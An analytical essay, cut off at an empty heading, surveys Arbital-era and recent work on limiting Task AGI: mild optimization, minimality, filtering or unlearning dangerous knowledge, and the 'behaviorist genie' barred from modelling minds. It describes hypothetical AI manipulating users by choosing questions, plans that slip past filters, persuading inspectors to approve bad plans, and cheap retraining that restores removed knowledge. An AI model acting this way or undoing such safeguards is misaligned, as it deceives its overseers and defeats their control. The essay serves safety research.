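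People have limited time for questions, so the AI must choose what to ask and how to phrase it. If it makes those choices to do well at its task, it has an incentive to influence the answers. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that takes instructions will by default predict greater success where the instructions are easier. Suppose the user wants every car in a city painted, including those in locked garages. The AI could ask, "Shall I leave private property alone?" Most people would say yes, which would make the AI's job much smaller. Both the question and the answer are honest, but the AI chose the question to get easier instructions.

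An impact penalty can add to this incentive. An AI that expects many tasks would do better if its users preferred tasks with little impact. It would also benefit if they approved extra consequences in advance, even by mistake, because approved consequences no longer count against it. To remove the incentive, its makers would have to design the AI to have no preference about which answer its users give, and Arbital offers no method for this. Having a person approve each plan is therefore only as safe as the process that decides what the person sees.

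### Later work on over-optimization

Work on limiting optimization has continued since Arbital closed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide when somebody pushes hard to raise it. The paper argues that developers cannot put everything they intend into a formal objective, so strong enough optimization will eventually make the score diverge from what they intended. Nobody can tell beforehand at what point this will happen, and a developer who keeps optimizing may pass that point and lose control irreversibly.

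This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how close any particular system is to the breaking point. If it is right, it strengthens the case for something like a quantilizer, whose bound requires a known level of risk under ordinary behaviour but doesn't require anyone to know where the score starts to mislead. Developers already use a looser form of the idea when they train language models on human feedback, where they commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Such a penalty usually limits the average drift, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single plan can become. A model can stay within the average limit and still make a few dangerous actions far more likely than they were.

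The maximizer in the car example exceeds its instructions because it pursues a last fraction of certainty. An AI agent could also exceed its instructions because it misunderstood its limits, or because its training rewarded results without penalising how it got them. Mild optimization would help with an agent that tries too hard, but an agent that misunderstood its limits could exceed them without trying hard.

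## The minimality principle: the least dangerous thinking that will do the job

Mild optimization and low impact restrain an AI once it has a task, but people still have to choose the task and decide how capable an AI to build for it. Arbital's rule for both decisions is the minimality principle, which Yudkowsky also called the "Principle of Least Everything". It assumes that the people who build the first AGI will be in such a dangerous position that each small increase in the AI's power adds a little more danger. The AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop later AGIs from destroying the world.

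### Ranking plans by the thinking they need

For Yudkowsky, the least dangerous plan is the one that "requires the least dangerous cognition from the AGI executing it", even if another plan contains fewer actions that look risky. Most people would instead judge a plan's danger by its physical steps, and would worry about explosives, poisons or heavy machinery.

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and an AI could save the residents either by blasting a new channel for the water or by writing each resident a personal message that persuades them to leave. Blasting the channel takes tonnes of explosive, but the AI only has to think about rock, water and explosives. To write the messages, it has to work out what would change the mind of every resident, including those determined to stay. An AI that can do this to the residents can probably do it to its operators too, so blasting may well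 be the safer plan by Yudkowsky's measure.

He did not argue for this measure at length, but the rest of Arbital makes the reason fairly clear. Engineers know what explosives do and can clear the area first, and a bad blast does limited damage. People know much less about containing an AI that is working out how to influence them, and if it goes wrong, they may lose the ability to correct it. Arbital prefers engineering to alignment research by the same measure.

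The principle is hard to apply because Yudkowsky gave no scale for dangerous thinking, so its users would have to rank plans by judgement and could disagree. They must also account for physical damage, since a plan that needs only simple thinking about rock could still flood the next town downstream. The principle makes most sense as a way to compare the risks of losing control of the AI, with ordinary engineering safety as a separate requirement.

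### Making dangerous thoughts rare

The second half of the principle is about the AI's thinking. If a kind of thought is dangerous but the task sometimes requires it, the AI should have as few thoughts of that kind as possible. Yudkowsky's example is asking how to achieve some end using strategies from every domain the AI knows about.

If the paint in a car factory dries too slowly, an AI that searches only within chemistry might suggest a different solvent or a warmer drying room. An AI that searches every domain might also consider persuading the inspector to accept wet paint, or taking over the local power station to run more heaters. Yudkowsky thought an AGI would sometimes need to search this widely, but he wanted routine operations to stay within one domain and programmers to be able to see each wider search. The AI would need permission before starting a wider search, and operators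 would have to check the results before the AI continued.

Some invented numbers show why the count might matter. Suppose that each cross-domain search has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and that the searches are independent of each other. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* searches is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This comes to about 1% with 10 searches and about 63% with 1,000. An AI that finishes the job with 10 searches is therefore far safer than one that needs 1,000, even though each search is just as risky.

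The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all the searches run on the same AI. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the AI's goals contain a flaw that makes every wide search end in disaster. The first search is fatal if the flaw exists, and none of the searches do harm if it doesn't, so cutting their number from 1,000 to 10 leaves the total risk at one in 1,000.

Most real flaws would probably fall between these two cases. For instance, a flaw might cause harm only when the AI gets an unusual kind of request, and an AI that runs fewer searches is less likely to get one. Running fewer searches also helps the people who supervise the AI. If an operator needs an hour to examine each search, 10 searches take little more than a working day, while 1,000 take about 25 weeks. An operator with 1,000 searches to review will probably start approving them without examining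 them.

### "Don't run the search"

Yudkowsky advised developers not to rely on letting an AI search without restriction and then blocking the bad results. In *Limited AGI*, he reduced this advice to "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure the search returns the right answer. He derived it from what Arbital calls the non-adversarial principle, that developers should not build an AI whose own efforts work against their safeguards.

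In the paint factory, a filter might reject any plan that involves bribery or breaking into computers. The AI then looks for the highest-scoring plan that gets through the filter. If the filter's designers forgot to include threats, the AI may well return a plan to threaten the inspector, even if it doesn't resent the filter. The more thorough the search, the more of the designers' oversights it finds. An AI that only ever compares solvents and temperatures never produces a plan about the inspector, so it doesn't need a filter to catch such plans.

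The same distinction came up in the comments under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a post about MIRI's strategy. A reader asked whether developers could simply keep a system well below the level of intelligence at which a known problem would appear. The reply was that they would probably be in a very bad position if they had to depend much on this for their first AGI. A promising system would not even try to solve the problems its developers didn't want solved. A system that tried and failed, perhaps for lack of hardware, would be much less reassuring, because someone might add hardware or the developers might have misjudged how much it needed.

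Developers can follow this advice only if they know which searches their system is running. An AGI might run a wide search without any step that its developers would recognise as a search. So MIRI wanted developers to be able to say what problem each part of an AGI was working on. Nobody can yet do this in any detail for a large language model.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI's reason for leaving a limit in place might be connected with corrigibility. Almost anyone building a helper whose goals might be slightly wrong would want to limit what it could do. An AI that understood this, and regarded itself as such a helper, would have a reason to keep its own limits. Getting an AI to reason this way is the harder version of the corrigibility problem, which nobody had solved.

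### The "minimal aligned AGI"

In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) called the idea a "minimal aligned AGI". The post's eight-step account of how things might turn out well includes building such a system, an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult, and expected each added capability to make it much harder.

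Some readers took the phrase to mean a "minimally aligned" AGI. At least two of them thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then deploy, or to build a weak system instead of a reliable one. MIRI added a correction by Rob Bensinger, who wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety, and that they should *also* give it as few capabilities as they can.

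*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* adds the demanding condition that a good design should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out to be much smarter than intended. This rules out any design that is safe only because the system is weak. Minimality still matters under this condition, because developers can never be sure they have met it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they have a 95% chance of properly aligning each capability, independently of the others. They would get all of them right about 60% of the time with ten capabilities, and about 86% of the time with three. Minimality gives them fewer chances to make a mistake, and safe failure protects them if they misjudge how capable the system is.

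One reader of the clarifications asked how a minimal aligned AGI differs from a Task AGI, and whether developers were supposed to build one and then use it to build the other. No one answered in the comments. The two terms seem to describe the same system, since the fundraising post says that "task-directed AGI systems" would do the technical work and that this requires a minimal aligned AGI. "Task" would then describe the orders the system takes, and "minimal" would describe its abilities.

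Another commenter doubted that a minimal AGI could exist. It is hard to imagine a "minimal" version of a machine that does arithmetic, the commenter wrote, because anyone who understands arithmetic well enough to build a useful one can build a perfect one. Intelligence might also rest on one simple method, in which case the first people to find it would get all of its abilities at once.

### Red cars and blue cars

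The approach works only if developers can make an AI good at what its task requires without also making it good at dangerous things.

*Limited AGI* gives the two reasons mentioned earlier to expect trouble: an AI's incentive to gain ability, and its lack of separate modules for separate skills. Yudkowsky concluded that developers need to understand an AI's inner processes well before they can tell which limits are easy to impose. Some abilities may be naturally separable while others are not, and developers can't tell which from a list of the abilities people would like to remove.

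In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky illustrated the point by saying that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Training finds patterns for steering, braking and reading the road that work for a car of any colour. Leaving blue cars out of the training would not make the system unable to drive them, though developers might get it to refuse.

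As further evidence, he noted that people design cars without a part of the brain that evolved for car design. He also cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had once argued against him that AI would need separate training for many specific domains, but GPT-3 turned out to be simpler in design and more general in its abilities than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would be.

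The comparison is a problem for Yudkowsky's own proposals, since he still hoped for an AGI that would think about engineering and very little else. In the same conversation he guessed that the first workable alignment solution would consist almost entirely of getting the AI not to think about dangerous topics it didn't need. The small remainder would be getting it to think about a necessary dangerous topic without coming up with a deadly strategy. This is consistent with the red-car argument if the AI *could* think about the other topics but doesn't. Its makers would then have to give it a reliable disposition to leave those topics alone, so minimality would reduce the alignment work but not substitute for it.

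In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from early 2025, Mateusz was more hopeful about keeping the abilities apart. He described a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are capable enough to be very useful but lack the combination of abilities that would make them catastrophic. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already in this zone because it is powerful in biology and can do almost nothing else. He also pointed to the uneven abilities of language models at the time, one of which could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly.

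That unevenness is weak support, because nobody designed it, and Mateusz conceded that it might disappear. AlphaFold is a better example, but it doesn't plan or run experiments. Mateusz's example of a more ambitious system is a laboratory assistant that searches the literature for possible drugs and tests them. It would need to understand research papers and fix accidents in its experiments, but it must not understand human psychology well or know how to copy itself to another computer. It is disputed whether anyone could train such an assistant. A commenter replied that, at the current level of understanding, it seemed hard to get an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain but can't reason about general problems such as how to take over the world.

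### Taking knowledge out of a model

Researchers can test this premise on a small scale by trying to remove one subject from a language model and then measuring how well the model performs on that subject and on related ones.

The easiest way is to train a finished model to forget, which researchers call unlearning, but this mostly hides the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier experiments with recovery rates above 88% after some retraining. An unlearned model is therefore much like the AI behind a filter, since the dangerous material is still there and is only blocked from coming out.

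In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues kept the material out from the start. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. For the filtered models, they removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

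O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about potentially dangerous biology. The standard test has four answers to each question, and always choosing the longest one scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no clear loss on tests of other knowledge and common sense. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. This was more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

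This result counts against a strong version of the red-car argument, in which a model good at biology in general would be good at every part of it. But facts about biological threats are a small, specialised part of biology. Medicine overlaps with biology far more, so removing it is a harder test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology intact.

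Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole documents about medicine, and for others they hid only the medical words and phrases from the training process. When they hid words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Hiding words and phrases also left the model close to chance on questions from two medical exams, slightly worse at biology, and no worse at other sciences.

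Both methods worked better on larger models. This is encouraging for minimality, because a larger and more general model might have filled in the missing subject by itself. Rathi and Radford warned that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip through the filter or that it finds with a search tool. Their largest model was far smaller than current commercial systems, so their results can't show whether this would happen, or at what scale.

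Filtering also requires a new training run for every combination of subjects a developer might want to leave out. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoided this by adding a small removable module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. The developer can later switch off the module, which removes most of the skill. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the results were close to those of filtering. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that removed biology from a model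 trained on Wikipedia and did less damage to its other knowledge than filtering did.

### Where the separation fails

Some of the same experiments show how much a model can learn about a subject from text on other subjects. Before turning to virology, Roland and colleagues tested their method on children's stories sorted by topic. A model that had seen no stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines have nearly everything in common with other stories. Medical text has many facts and terms of its own, which is probably why Rathi and Radford could remove so much more.

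Protein models gave a similarly mixed result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though with a wide margin of error, and 99% as much on other proteins. But most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses. On the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one, so a developer who filtered out viruses to keep a model from learning about influenza would have failed.

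*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found a different obstacle, using an artificial task in which some skills build on others. Networks sometimes had to train on broad data before they could learn a narrow skill, because they needed to learn easier skills first. Skills were also often spread over many parts of a trained network, so researchers could not cleanly separate one from the rest. If advanced engineering resembles these skills, developers may have to train an AI broadly first and try to narrow it afterwards, the order that has worked worst for language models.

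Removed knowledge is also fairly cheap to restore. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins with further training that cost about $80 at most. They estimated that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if somebody already had suitable data. The data could cost much more, since O'Brien and colleagues noted that the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made retraining harder by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

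These drawbacks matter most when a developer publishes a model and strangers can retrain it. The makers of a Task AGI could keep their system private, and would worry more about the AI acquiring the missing knowledge on its own. In one experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a summary of a research paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. The models lacked the facts but could use them once supplied, or in Yudkowsky's terms, could drive a blue car as soon as somebody gave them one. An AGI that could search the internet or run its own experiments would not need anyone to give it the facts.

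Filtering is also much less effective against tendencies than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that it works for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of the training documents contain it. Filtering did not reliably prevent models from producing toxic text, which takes no special knowledge. The incentive to gain resources and ability looks more like a tendency than a fact, so there is no set of documents a developer could delete to remove it.

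Nobody has yet removed anything like the ability to plan across domains while keeping a model good at engineering. Even for narrower abilities, it is still unclear when models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless data and how this changes with scale, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The experiments do suggest that a subject is easier to remove if it has its own vocabulary and literature. Knowledge of human minds, which the behaviorist genie was supposed to do without, has neither, because almost everything people write contains some of it.

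## The behaviorist genie: an AI barred from modelling minds in detail

A behaviorist genie is a Task AGI that may know a great deal about steel, cells or molecules but very little about minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI whose makers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than a "whitelisted" (approved) class of models allows. The restriction covers human minds, other AIs and possibly the AI's own mind.

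The AI could still know some facts about people, such as that an adult weighs about 75 kilograms, that a doorway should be two metres high, and that passengers in a certain building press the lift button 900 times a day. It could not work out why a passenger took the stairs after an argument with a colleague. The name refers to the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, whose members studied stimuli and responses at a time when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

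The page's revision history contains two older names for the design, "Butlerian genie" and "mindblind". The first comes from a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." One version also described the design as under tentative consideration and not a settled line of research, a caution that the current text omits.

According to Arbital, the developers of a behaviorist genie would still have to solve most of the problems of Task AGI, including corrigibility. But the restriction on modelling minds might make those problems significantly easier while leaving the AI able to do engineering on the scale of a pivotal act. Arbital describes it as one of the few known designs that might offer both advantages.

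### Five dangers that involve minds

"Mindcrime" is Bostrom's word for moral harm that an AI does through its own thinking, for example if its thoughts contain conscious beings who suffer. Suppose an AI has to predict whether a negotiator will accept an offer. The more accurate its model of her is, the more the model has in common with her, and at some level of detail the model may itself be a person. Some existing prediction methods run many possible versions of a system and keep those that match the observations. An AI that used such a method to predict the negotiator might create ten thousand people who each worry briefly about the offer, and then delete them.

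The model would not have to copy her neurons or share her experiences to be a person. Arbital's page on mindcrime concedes that an advanced AI might work with probabilities over many possible people and never simulate a particular individual. Nobody knows whether that kind of model could be conscious too. An AI could also run any number of models for each living person, so the victims might far outnumber the world's population. Even ordinary tasks can give an AI reason to model minds, since reading the instructions for a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

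A second danger is that conscious beings might arise in the AI's other processes. An AI considering upgrades might run and delete huge numbers of possible future versions of itself. A bar on modelling minds would prevent this, but the most efficient program for allocating memory might also turn out to be a self-aware agent. The bar would not rule that out, because a memory allocator doesn't model anybody, so the makers would have to check the AI's own components as well.

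Phil Goetz, commenting on the page, objected that it used "sentient" and "sapient" interchangeably. He argued that if intelligence alone gave a being moral status, building any AI would be mindcrime, whether or not it simulated people. Arbital also complained that nobody outside MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute ever talked about the problem. The subject has since become less obscure. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) wrote that it was time to consider a society in which some digital minds might be sentient.

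The third danger is that the AI might reason about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, perhaps while trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Suppose its goal refers to whoever is typing its instructions. A distant superintelligence could run 999 simulations of this AI, each with the same keystrokes. If the AI can't tell which of the 1,000 instances it is and gives each equal weight, it will conclude that it has a 99.9% chance of being in a simulation, where its "programmers" are whatever the superintelligence wants them to be.

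Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) explains that the harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence, which would not need to send a signal to Earth. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* says that an agent is safe from this danger to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind.

One commenter thought it futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can already imagine. Another comment was that an AI that wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation ought to learn that it wasn't. The reply was that the superintelligence might really run the simulations, in which case the AI's belief would be correct. Either way, a Task AGI has no known need to think about aliens, so this part of the restriction would barely limit what it could do.

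The fourth danger is that the AI manipulates its programmers. To choose a misleading question, an AI has to predict how people will understand it, so without a good model of them it would be unable to mislead them even though it still had an incentive to. However, Skinner's own work suggests a gap in this protection, because he trained pigeons to peck at targets by rewarding them, without any theory of what a pigeon thinks. An AI could likewise learn by trial and error which wording gets approval. A table of wordings and approval rates is a very crude model of a mind, so the approved class would have to exclude some crude models of the programmers as well as detailed ones.

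Finally, an AI that redesigns its own reasoning has to reason about its own mind. The hope stated on Arbital was only that the restriction would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". A behaviorist genie might still design faster chips for itself, because that is a problem about materials and circuits.

### Two ways to build it

One possible design is a system that may modify itself but can detect when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds, and then sends that problem to an approved kind of model. To predict when a building's lifts would be busy, for instance, it would use daily counts of button presses rather than reason about individual passengers.

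To avoid mindcrime, this system needs a "nonperson predicate", a test that can establish that a program is not a person. In Yudkowsky's original proposal, *Nonperson Predicates*, the test returns 1 for every person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the program is safe to run, while a result of 1 is inconclusive. The AI could use several such tests and run a program if any of them returned 0. Yudkowsky hoped that quick tests would approve most of the models the AI needed, leaving more specific tests for models of actual people.

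A test that always returned 1 would never approve a person, but it would be useless because the AI could not run anything. A useful test has to approve enough programs for the AI to understand the world and enough components to build the AI itself, which is much harder. It can't approve every model of gravity, for example, because a sufficiently large system of orbiting bodies could act as a computer that runs a person. If the test blocks the most direct ways of modelling a human, the AI's next best way may be another conscious model that the test fails to recognise.

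Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in the comments that the test must not create a person while it runs. Analysing a complicated program might involve simulating parts of it, so the makers would need to know that the analysis was safe before running it. They couldn't use the same test to find out, because running the test on itself raises the same question.

The AI's makers also can't simply ask it to work out what consciousness is. It might simulate people thinking for a thousand years to predict what they would conclude after that long. Arbital calls this a development-order problem, because the makers would need the answer before they could safely ask for it.

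The self-modifying design also needs to reliably detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans only partly affect. The makers might allow a somewhat better model of the programmers' intentions, as long as it was not good enough for the AI to manipulate them. Modelling distant civilizations should be easier to exclude without damaging the rest of the AI's knowledge, since no aliens are visible.

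In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Yudkowsky described the general idea behind all of these restrictions, which is to keep an AI from modelling some part of reality or to allow it only restricted models of that part. This is difficult because facts are connected. Suppose an AI must predict everything in the world except the contents of somebody's basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the owner's shopping and the smell in the hall. To predict these better, the AI might build something that functions as a model of the basement without being labelled as one.

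Keeping an AI from learning one fact can require keeping it from others that imply it. A mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111, and would also have to avoid adding up the digits of 333, because they sum to 9 and any number whose digits sum to 9 is divisible by 9. Yudkowsky noted that a practical exclusion may not need to be this strict, since a genie could be safe with a poor model of people, and its other predictions could be somewhat worse than the best possible.

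The exclusion must also survive self-modification. If it makes the AI's predictions worse, an AI that seeks better predictions has a reason to leave the exclusion out of its next version. The makers would need an AI that doesn't seek the missing knowledge, which is a stronger requirement than being currently unable to get it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to achieve this.

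The other design is a known-algorithm AI that its makers have built to be poor at modelling people and distant superintelligences. Since it does not rewrite itself, and its makers know what kinds of models it uses, it would start out without detailed models of minds. The makers would have to stop it from building such models elsewhere, for example in a second AI. They could also require human approval for every new subject and never approve "how to influence a programmer".

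This approach depends on people keeping up with the AI's requests. Arbital's example is an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling once a second. That makes 86,400 requests a day, and checking each for a minute would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. The approach looks practical only if such requests are rare.

### Steel prices and factory crews

Suppose a behaviorist genie is told to build a large machine and needs to predict next week's steel price. An approved model might take this week's price, adjust it for the season and allow for typical variation. This would be good enough in an uneventful week.

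Then steelworkers threaten to strike. The price now depends on whether their union accepts an offer, and on what traders expect other traders to do. The AI could add to its model the share of past strike threats that led to strikes, which carries little information about any individual. It could then add how this union's leader has voted before, her public statements, and finally an estimate of what she believes her members will accept. Each addition improves the forecast, but by the last one the AI is modelling a particular person's thoughts about other people's thoughts. No obvious point in this sequence separates economics from psychology, so the makers would have to choose a cut-off and accept worse forecasts as a result.

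Predicting a factory crew is harder to avoid. Suppose a casting must cool for six hours before anyone opens the mould, but the shift ends after five. Factory records might show that crews follow such procedures 97% of the time. That figure is probably an acceptable model of the crew, but the records were collected under other conditions, and the figure may not apply to tired people who want to go home. To find out, the AI would have to consider their motives.

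An engineer could instead fit a lock that keeps the mould shut until it is cool, so that the genie no longer needs to know what the crew will decide. Many uncertainties about people can be removed this way, but that gives the AI a reason to prefer designs in which human decisions make no difference. If the crew had a good reason to open the mould early, such as a fire, the lock would stop them. Someone who understands people would have to look for such cases before approving the plan.

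These examples suggest that a rule against subjects such as economics or factory management would be too broad. The AI's developers would do better to limit the level of detail, so that it can use average behaviour but can't reconstruct an individual's reasoning. They would also have to stop it from combining many permitted averages into a good model of one person.

### Can advanced engineering do without minds?

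The behaviorist genie is useful only if the engineering that matters requires little knowledge of minds. Molecular machinery is a favourable example because whether an arrangement of atoms holds together depends on physics. Yudkowsky described a similar AI in later online discussions. He thought a project would have better odds, though not good ones, with a single AGI that thought only about nanotechnology and one use for it. He said an alarm should go off if the AI thought about minds at all.

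A sceptical reader asked how anyone knew that the technology needed for a pivotal act could be designed without thinking about minds. The reply cited biology and theoretical design work such as Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* as evidence that machines of this kind are physically possible. But that doesn't show they can be designed without thinking about minds, because building a machine may involve a great deal of human activity even if physics can fully describe the machine itself.

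Another participant argued that published results on very small structures come from different laboratories, with different equipment and technicians, and that even a superintelligence might be unable to tell from them what is true without doing its own experiments. An AI that used these papers would have to judge which authors had been careful and what they had left out, which is the toaster-instructions problem again. It could avoid some of this by measuring everything itself, but that would take a lot of robotic labour. The calculations are therefore the easiest part to do without modelling minds. Learning from human work is harder, and so is using the finished technology around people, where operators would have to supply the judgement the AI lacks.

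### What the AI gives up

Arbital calls the restriction "very severe" and says it blocks several obvious ways of finding out what people value. An AI can learn values by watching what people do, asking them questions, or predicting what they would say after more thought. Each method works better with a better model of those people. A behaviorist genie asked to cure cancer could learn from examples that dead patients don't count as cured, but would have trouble predicting which side effects a patient would accept for another year of life.

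For the same reason, the genie would be poorly suited to alignment research. A researcher who wants an AI to pursue what people intend has to think about human intentions and about how an AI might misread or evade them, and the genie's makers have kept it away from both subjects. It would also struggle to explain its results, since a useful explanation depends on what the reader already understands. It might prove a theorem that a researcher had stated precisely, or design better computers. But its makers would have to remove the restriction meant to make it safe before it could do the parts of the work that require thinking about minds.

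Paul Christiano raised two objections in a comment under the Arbital page. He could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day, but thought this so unlikely that people should leave it until they had run out of urgent things to think about.

His first objection was that people would not give up so much usefulness for safety. They might if the world became very well coordinated or a well-coordinated group took control of it, and if every other reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. This is a strong objection to the behaviorist genie as a commercial product, since a competitor's AI that understands customers would sell better. It is weaker if one careful project plans to use the AI for a single pivotal act. But that project would still need enough of a lead to be able to use a less capable AI, and Arbital gives no reason to expect such a lead.

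Christiano also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine a solution to AI control that would keep an AI safe only until it started thinking about people. He called such a failure "a super scary bug", a sign that something was deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble in another way. He assumed that MIRI would agree.

This second objection is convincing when applied to manipulation. An AI that would deceive its programmers if it understood them has a bad incentive, and keeping it ignorant only hides that incentive. MIRI's condition that a design should still fail safely if the AI turns out smarter than intended supports Christiano. The objection is weaker for mindcrime. An AI with no wish to deceive anyone could still harm simulated people by predicting too accurately, because it and its makers might not know that the simulations were conscious.

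### Later arguments against human models

DeepMind's Ramana Kumar and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant made a broader case for the same restriction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were concerned with any AI that models human preferences, approval or behaviour, and asked researchers to put more work into designs that don't. Their most useful argument is about checking an AI's work.

Suppose an AGI designs a city's mass transit system, and people inspect the plan before building it. They can't measure directly whether the plan is good, so they judge it by how it looks to them. To use invented figures, an AI that knows only about transport considers 100 plans, of which 10 are good and look good, and another 5 are bad but look good by accident. Of the 15 plans that would pass inspection, 10 are good, or about 67%. Now suppose the AI also knows what people find convincing, and presents another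 40 of the bad plans so well that they pass too. Only 10 of the 55 plans that pass are then good, or about 18%.

Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to preparing for a test by studying old test papers. The score goes up, but it becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject. They acknowledged that avoiding human models only reduces the problem. If developers keep rejecting or adjusting AIs until the plans look good, they may end up with one that fools them by accident. They expected this pressure to be weaker because the AI would not be searching for ways to please the developers.

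They also made an argument that partly answers Christiano's second objection. Developers may have a sound theory of alignment and still make a mistake in the code. One wrong plus or minus sign would make an AI with an abstract goal, like solving puzzles, do badly at it, but an AI that aims at human preferences might work hard to bring about whatever people like least. Others could also threaten to harm people to extort concessions from an AI that cares about them. In both cases the worst outcomes depend on the AI having information about people, so a mistake would be less dangerous in an AI without it.

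Kumar and Garrabrant did not think these arguments decisive. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains some information about the people who designed it. An AI that doesn't understand people also needs very exact instructions, and people tend to leave things out when they write them. Garrabrant and the AI researcher Rohin Shah discussed a further difficulty in 2021. If people supervise an AI's thinking and correct it, the AI is likely to learn about them in order to satisfy them. Developers who insist on an AI that knows nothing about people may therefore have to give up a form of supervision that could make it much safer.

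In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar proposal called "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use tools that reveal its internal workings to check that it never thinks about anything else. Hubinger warned that a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build another model that thinks about the rest. He also thought that the best possible STEM AI would probably have goals that conflict with people's, so its safety would depend on the checks working.

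Hubinger argued that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal he compared it with, could not do alignment work, because its safety came from not thinking about humans, which ruled out thinking about how to align AIs with them. It might even leave the world worse off by making powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align. He suggested that developers could reduce this risk by choosing projects that might help alignment indirectly, such as simulating a human brain, but was unsure whether this would work.

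### Models trained on human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI would be much less likely to develop models of people if it trained in virtual worlds than if it trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading general-purpose AIs trained them on human text, which rewards the ability to model minds that the behaviorist genie was supposed to lack. For example, a language model can better predict what a suspect in a detective story will say next if it keeps track of what she knows and what she thinks the detective knows.

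In 2024, Street and colleagues reported that language models had reached adult human performance on higher-order theory-of-mind tasks. These tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben knows about Carla. A model can pass them without containing anything like a person, so the result is weak evidence about mindcrime. It matters more for manipulation, because an AI that can follow several layers of belief has much of what it needs to mislead someone.

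The usual next stage of training takes these models further from the behaviorist design, because developers collect human judgements of a model's answers and often train a second model to predict them. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model was a highly accurate predictor of whether people would approve of an outcome. They advised developers to decide at the start whether to use human models, since it is best either to build them very well or to leave them out completely. Building a behaviorist genie now would mean starting with different training data and giving up the main source of general ability in today's models.

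## Christiano's objection: replacing human orders with predicted ones

A behaviorist genie would know too little about people to guess its user's orders, so it would have to keep asking for them. Paul Christiano thought that an AI that understood people better could guess most of its orders with little loss of safety. Around December 2015, in the comments under Arbital's page on Task AGI, he and Yudkowsky argued about what people contribute by staying involved in an AI's decisions, and how badly things could go if predictions replaced that involvement.

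### Act-based agents

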